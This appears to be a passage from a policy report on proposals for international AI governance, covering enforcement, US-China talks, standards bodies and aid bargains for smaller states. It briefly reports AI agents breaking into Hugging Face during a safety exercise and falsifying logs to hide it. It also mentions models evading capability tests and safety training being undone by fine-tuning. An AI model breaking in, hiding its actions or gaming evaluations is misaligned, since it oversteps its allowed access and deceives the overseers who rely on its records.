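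The company's government would also have to want to stop the violation. China gained little from illegal foam, which caused it some embarrassment. A government that hoped its leading AI company would overtake a rival country's might be slow to investigate.

A state's own secret project would be harder to deal with. In Iraq and the Soviet Union, defectors supplied information that inspectors lacked, so protecting and rewarding whistleblowers would probably be worthwhile. Rewards can also cause problems. The United States has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, and Iran complained that this could tempt IAEA inspectors to spy.

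China or the United States could veto any Security Council penalty against itself. Negotiators could borrow the snapback idea and make a benefit, such as access to other members' chips, lapse unless members voted to renew it. That might deter a middle-sized country, but it would hardly deter one that makes its own chips or controls everyone else's supply. That leaves retaliation in kind. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study of 48 wars by the political scientist James Morrow, who found that violations of the laws of war almost always led the other side to violate them too. If the United States discovered a large secret Chinese training run, or China discovered an American one, the agreement would therefore very likely end.

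Penalties for violating an AI treaty could harm film studios and broadcasters that had broken no rule. If a ministry ran a secret AI project and other members cut off the country's chips and commercial models in response, a minority-language broadcaster that used those models for subtitles would lose them too. An exemption for cultural services could reduce the harm, as long as the ministry couldn't use the exempted services.

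Enforcement needs no inspectorate when a studio copies an actor's voice without consent. The actor or a fan can notice the copy, and a national court can check the contract and order the studio to pay damages or withdraw the film. A treaty would help mainly when the studio is abroad, and here the Montreal Protocol's methods transfer rather well. Members could refuse to distribute films that use unlicensed clones, wherever the studio is, and richer members could pay for legal help for performers in poorer ones. The import rule would need careful drafting to survive a trade complaint like the one China lost over foreign films and books (DS363). Few governments would leave such an agreement in a security crisis, because national defence seldom depends on cloning actors' voices, although some might want to keep the option of faking their opponents' voices. Removing the film from most large streaming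 services would solve most of the actor's problem, even if a pirate site kept a copy.

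## Which governments and companies want an agreement, and what could they accept?

By late November 2026, 32 states and the European Commission had signed a call to explore an international institution for the most advanced AI. Such an institution would achieve little without the United States and China, which had agreed only to hold talks and to warn each other of accidents. Both might accept shared testing methods and incident reports, but neither shows much sign of being willing to admit inspectors. Hardly anyone involved mentions films or books, although governments without leading AI companies increasingly ask for models that work in their own languages.

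### The leaders' call

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the call in New York on 21 September in response to a series of alarming incidents. In one, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, nearly 700 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) built on OpenAI's models broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide the break-in.

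In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), leaders want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

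The first signatories were 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. The leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa were also among them. Kazakhstan's president signed too, although his country is a founder of China's World AI Cooperation Organization, so at least one government sees no conflict between the two. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, as Hindustan Times (2026) pointed out, and neither did those of Italy and Poland. France's absence need not mean hostility, since a separate call from a summit hosted by President Emmanuel Macron has the support of 17 states and 10 AI developers, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

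The call is not binding, and its wording is vague. "Enable verification" could mean inspectors in data centres or just an agreed way of testing models. The thresholds concern what a model can do rather than how much computation went into it, but the leaders did not name any. Capability thresholds avoid the weakness of a ceiling on training compute, but they make the institution depend on tests that a model may recognise and evade.

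Stubb has said in interviews that his "personal preference" is for a body like the IAEA within the UN, according to the Romanian site DCNews, relaying Politico. But he wants to keep other options open so that people don't reject the idea just because the UN is involved, an allusion to President Trump. Støre would like the G7 and the G20, under Britain's presidency, to take up the subject because both groups are smaller and more focused than the UN.

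The leaders did not mention culture, but they asked for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", and a culture ministry could argue that a translation model is one of those benefits. Nobody has proposed testing film scripts, so our film studio would have little to fear from the call as written, though mandatory testing might delay its next writing assistant.

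### What Washington has agreed to

President Trump prefers self-regulation. On 29 September he signed a one-page accord with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists its four measures: controls on what models can do during training and use, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to make sure problems get fixed. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties, and nobody has specified who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply.

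The accord does not rule out American legislation, since its signatories accepted that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Trump has been firmer about rules from abroad. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

Trump's remarks after meeting President Xi Jinping in Washington in September are a more serious problem for anyone who wants an inspectorate. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him claiming an American lead over China of "at least a year" and adding, "I'm not looking to open it up". A government can dislike regulation and still let inspectors count its chips, as the United States let them count its missiles, but it is harder to see how a safeguards agency could work with a government that doesn't want its rival to see anything.

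### What Trump and Xi agreed

The September meeting produced a channel for the United States and China to tell each other about AI incidents, and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the Chinese foreign ministry and the White House described them in similar terms, except that the White House now calls AI "super intelligence".

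Neither government has publicly defined an incident. One investor quoted in the same article asked whether it could mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled break-in or a market crash. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expects the channel to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A forged video of a president announcing a missile launch might qualify, since hotlines are meant to prevent that sort of misunderstanding, but a cloned actor's voice would not.

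Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). At the meeting, Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and for always keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but the meeting produced no breakthrough. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China had objected.

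### What China wants

China speaks more favourably of international rules. In November 2025 Xi told Asian and Pacific leaders that a world AI organisation could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community" (Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*). The resulting organisation has no known power to carry out inspections, so supporting it has not required China to open its laboratories to inspectors.

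In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue that China is gaining influence in developing countries by offering development and inclusion, and that its cheap open-weight models are spreading Chinese standards. They concede that China's diplomacy may be more performance than substance, but still think the United States should help write international rules instead of treating them all as limits on its sovereignty.

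Their description of China's domestic rules matters more for film-makers. The rules govern what data developers may train a model on and what it may generate, and they require developers to complete registration and review before offering a service. The guidelines behind them reflect the Communist Party's political concerns. If a common safety standard borrowed from these rules, a screenplay's politics could be treated as a safety issue. Western governments would presumably refuse, which is one reason to expect any standard both sides accept to cover only dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. A narrow standard would also suit our studio.

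### Britain and the United Nations

Britain did not sign the September call, but on 30 November the Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States and China, so the talks would at least begin with the countries an agreement needs. The compact seems more likely to be a political promise than a treaty. Cultural uses would fit best under "beneficial use", but negotiators might not think to include them.

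On 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, has said this would be a structure that countries could use to build their own safety systems, not a treaty or a regulation. The next day Guterres told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because their makers are held accountable, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

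Guterres leaves office at the end of December. Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat nominated by Tonga, was one of eight candidates to succeed him as of September. She went further than Guterres and called for regulating AI like nuclear weapons (Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026)). Taken literally, that would be bad for cultural uses because nuclear weapons, unlike reactors, have no civilian users to protect. But A-Baki was warning about a third world war and did not describe a treaty. She also said the United States and China would have to agree first.

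### What the companies have asked for

OpenAI's leaders first proposed an IAEA for superintelligence in 2023, and Guterres supported the idea. Less than a year later, Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reported that the search for a single institution had faded because AI raised too many problems, among too many parties, for one body to handle. It predicted several overlapping institutions instead, which is roughly what has appeared.

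Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, revived the proposal at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. *Sam Altman called for the creation of an "IAEA for artificial intelligence"* (Kalak, 2026) reports that he wanted a body to coordinate risk assessment and transparency for powerful AI, and mentioned biosecurity, automated threats and jobs. Others at the summit discussed requiring training data in many languages, which would help small film industries more than anything in Altman's appeal.

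In May OpenAI supported a different design, a body led by the United States with China as a member. It would develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and coordinate policy on high-risk uses, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), citing Bloomberg. That description doesn't mention inspectors. China has an obvious reason to refuse American leadership, which OpenAI, as an American company, has an obvious interest in.

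The industry is divided on whether to slow down. In September, Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Elon Musk of SpaceX called for slower development, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wanted to press ahead. By the end of the month, Amodei, Musk, Huang and Zuckerberg had signed Trump's accord, as had OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Since both camps signed so quickly, the accord probably requires little of either, and it is poor evidence of what a company would accept from a foreign inspector.

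### A standards body

In a Foreign Affairs essay, Robert Trager (2026), who works on AI governance at Oxford, sees little hope at present of a binding treaty on the pace of AI development. He recommends a body that would set safety standards and check whether governments have adopted them, but would never inspect companies.

The main model is the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering. The G7 created it in 1989 through a short paragraph in a summit declaration, which no country had to ratify. It examines whether each country's laws and regulators are good enough and puts countries that fail on a grey list or a black list. Participating states must apply extra scrutiny to transactions with blacklisted countries. The task force has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards.

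An AI version would work in much the same way:

1. Governments found the body at a summit and agree on standards. These might forbid models that pose serious biological risks, require outside safety evaluations, and allow AI to develop its own successors only under strict supervision.
2. Each member writes the standards into its own law and enforces them.
3. The body reads those laws, which are public, and certifies the countries that comply. It also gets data from the companies that supply computing power, and from leading developers.
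4. Members refuse to trade AI products, chips or cloud services with countries that fail.

The last step would give influence to countries without frontier models. The Netherlands makes the most advanced chip-making machines, South Korea makes memory chips, and Japan and Taiwan supply essential materials. Trager therefore thinks that the United States and China would probably join if their trading partners did, and that governments could build the body within months.

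That may be too optimistic. The Netherlands would need some courage to withhold its machines from American chip-makers. Passing a law also doesn't prove compliance, since a government could pass one and still secretly train a forbidden model. But the design avoids what Trump has most clearly ruled out, because nobody would have to open a laboratory to China.

None of the standards that Trager suggests would affect scripts or dubbed voices, but the blacklists of countries are more worrying. Banks often stop dealing with a blacklisted country altogether because one mistake can bring an enormous fine, so honest customers lose their accounts. AI companies might do the same. A minority-language broadcaster in a blacklisted country could lose its subtitling model because the country's parliament had not passed a law on biological risks. An exemption for cultural uses would not help much if suppliers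 found it safer to avoid the whole country.

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest a similar way to put pressure on AI companies without creating a new body, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). Countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members could admit AI companies to their combined market only if the companies accepted independent audits and testing before release. A company that refused would lose customers, but studios and broadcasters in those countries would lose access to its tool.

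### The aviation model

Civil aviation has common standards that states may openly decline to follow. The International Civil Aviation Organization, created by the 1944 Chicago Convention, adopts them. Under Article 38, a state that finds a standard impracticable, or considers a different approach necessary, must notify the organisation immediately. When the organisation amends a standard, a state that does not change its own rules has 60 days to give notice. The organisation then informs all other states.

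Under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention on civil aviation, countries must recognise one another's certificates for aircraft and crew only if the requirements behind them meet the common minimum. A state can depart from a standard, but others may then refuse its planes. The convention's scope also depends on a simple test of who is using the aircraft, since it covers civil aircraft but not those in military, customs or police service.

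Suppose an AI agreement on this pattern had a standard for labelling synthetic voices. A country could give notice that it exempted dubbed films whose actors had consented. Our studio could release its film there without a label, and distributors elsewhere would know why the label was missing and could decide whether to add one. This is more flexible than a reservation because a state normally has to make a reservation when it joins. Governments could protect cultural practices such as dubbing without first persuading everyone else to agree to an exception.

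The same flexibility would be useless against the danger that worries people most, because a government could comply with the procedure by giving notice that it will not limit the training of superintelligence. Aviation rules are also easier to enforce, since officials can ground a foreign aircraft when it lands but cannot withdraw an open-weight model that someone has already downloaded.

Gomes thinks commercial pressure could still lead countries to agree on common rules, as it did in aviation. When national rules diverge too much, companies ask for a single set because complying with it costs less. This argument is stronger for labels and test methods than for a limit that would stop companies from selling their best product.

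### Access to the laboratories

Gabriel Accascina, a former UN development official, proposes a smaller first step, a UN evaluation unit built from technical facilities the UN already owns. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart already test new models under voluntary agreements with the leading companies, and Accascina asks why the other 191 UN members should not have the same assurance. The companies would be invited to give the UN unit the same access.

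The companies might agree, because a UN evaluation would help them sell to governments that distrust both capitals, and would spare them dozens of separate deals. Accascina also points out that in 1953 nuclear capability was concentrated in two hostile powers, and the IAEA was founded four years later. The comparison makes the proposal look somewhat stronger than it is, because a UN unit with voluntary access would depend on invitations, much as the IAEA did at first, and a company could withdraw its invitation after a bad report.

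The unit would test models, not how people use them, so it could not become a film censor. It could still help smaller languages. Models' refusals are weaker in these languages, so a proper safety test has to cover them. A topic paper by the UN's scientific panel on AI also stressed the value of local-language tests, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit"*. Those tests need largely the same texts and native speakers that a translator would want.

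### The sceptics

Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy doubts that an IAEA for AI will exist. He told the news site Lenta.ru that calls for a comprehensive ban make political sense, but that verifying one would be practically impossible because the most advanced work may be secret. AI also has a huge number of users, spreads quickly and can be built into many other systems, and much of it has both civilian and military uses. He thinks the Pentagon's position matters too, because the American military understands how hard AI is to control.

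Like the earlier objections to the nuclear comparison, these are good reasons not to promise control over every use of AI, but weaker reasons to reject a limit on large training runs.

The political objections are harder to answer. Chan considers an AI arms-control treaty between the United States and China "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. McGuire thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, so neither side has much reason to stop. A treaty open to all countries would also be hard to agree on. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, said in July that finding agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker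 (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*).

These are judgements about current governments, and governments change their minds after disasters. It would be unwise to count on a disaster, but treaty negotiators can now cite a case of hundreds of AI agents breaking into another company, which they could not have done in 2025.

### What other countries would want in return

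Most states have no frontier AI developer, so signing a limit on training would change little for them now, but it might stop them from ever catching up. The nuclear treaty promised states in a similar position help with peaceful uses. Gomes proposes a comparable bargain for AI because computing power is unevenly spread. The United States has about three-quarters of the performance of the world's large AI clusters, and China has about 15%.

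Gomes argues that a country which rents a foreign model cheaply still can't adapt it to its own institutions and languages, and remains dependent on the company that supplies it. Poorer countries may therefore need their own chips, even though the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Accascina describes how the US government this year took Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone, then two weeks later restored it for about a hundred American institutions. Foreign users had no say. If our studio were in Nairobi, it could lose its writing assistant the same way, even without a treaty.

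Many of these countries would therefore value open-weight models most, since nobody can switch off a downloaded copy. But including such models in the bargain would conflict with the purpose of the agreement. Gomes cites experiments in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. The experiments also worked on a closed model that customers could fine-tune, so keeping weights secret would not solve the problem, but publishing them makes it impossible to correct later. Gomes would rely on checks built into the chips, and wants regional bodies, perhaps under the African Union or the Southeast Asian group ASEAN, to confirm that the chips follow the rules. To prevent political abuse, no single government could switch chips off, and the rules would lapse unless members renewed them.

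At the Bridgetown summit, small states made practical requests. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, and participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). Mottley also wanted buyers to have an off switch for the AI they purchase. Guterres has proposed a fund for building AI skills and capacity, with an initial target of about $3 billion, but the summit's declaration named no donors.

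That discussion included a round table on access and linguistic diversity. Vukosi Marivate, a member of the UN panel, said that models did markedly worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. A minister from the United Arab Emirates, which signed the September call, argued that AI should reflect the languages, cultures and heritage of the people it serves. She mentioned a model for the Emirati dialect and a project that uses satellite images to spot threats to heritage sites (WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026)).

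Models for local languages would be a cheap thing to include in a bargain. Marivate thinks that more than 1,000 languages have the basis to catch up. Our translation model takes one H100 chip about a day and a half to train, so a cluster of 16, the most that the draft treaties against superintelligence would leave unsupervised, could train one for each of 1,000 languages in:

1,000 models × 1.5 days ÷ 16 chips ≈ 94 days

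Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025, less than 0.02% of the proposed fund. The great powers could accept models this small without weakening anything they care about.

But permission to train small models is worth little, because no draft treaty would take it away. The text is the expensive part, because for many of those languages someone would have to record speakers, digitise archives and pay for rights. A useful promise would cover money for language collections, time on shared chips, and perhaps the release of older general-purpose models that experts had judged safe to publish. Gomes suggests pilot projects in health systems, farming advice and schools. Someone would have to ask for public broadcasting and film to be included, and culture ministers do not usually attend arms-control talks.

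The nuclear bargain also depended on suppliers withholding material from countries that refused safeguards. AI suppliers, by contrast, are competing to give their technology away. China offers developing countries cheap open models. The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* describes a US export programme that provides loans and a "tech corps" of advisers to help governments use American AI. A culture ministry that can get a decent model from either country has little reason to accept inspections in exchange for one, unless the agreement offers something neither country will supply, such as a say in when the model can be switched off.
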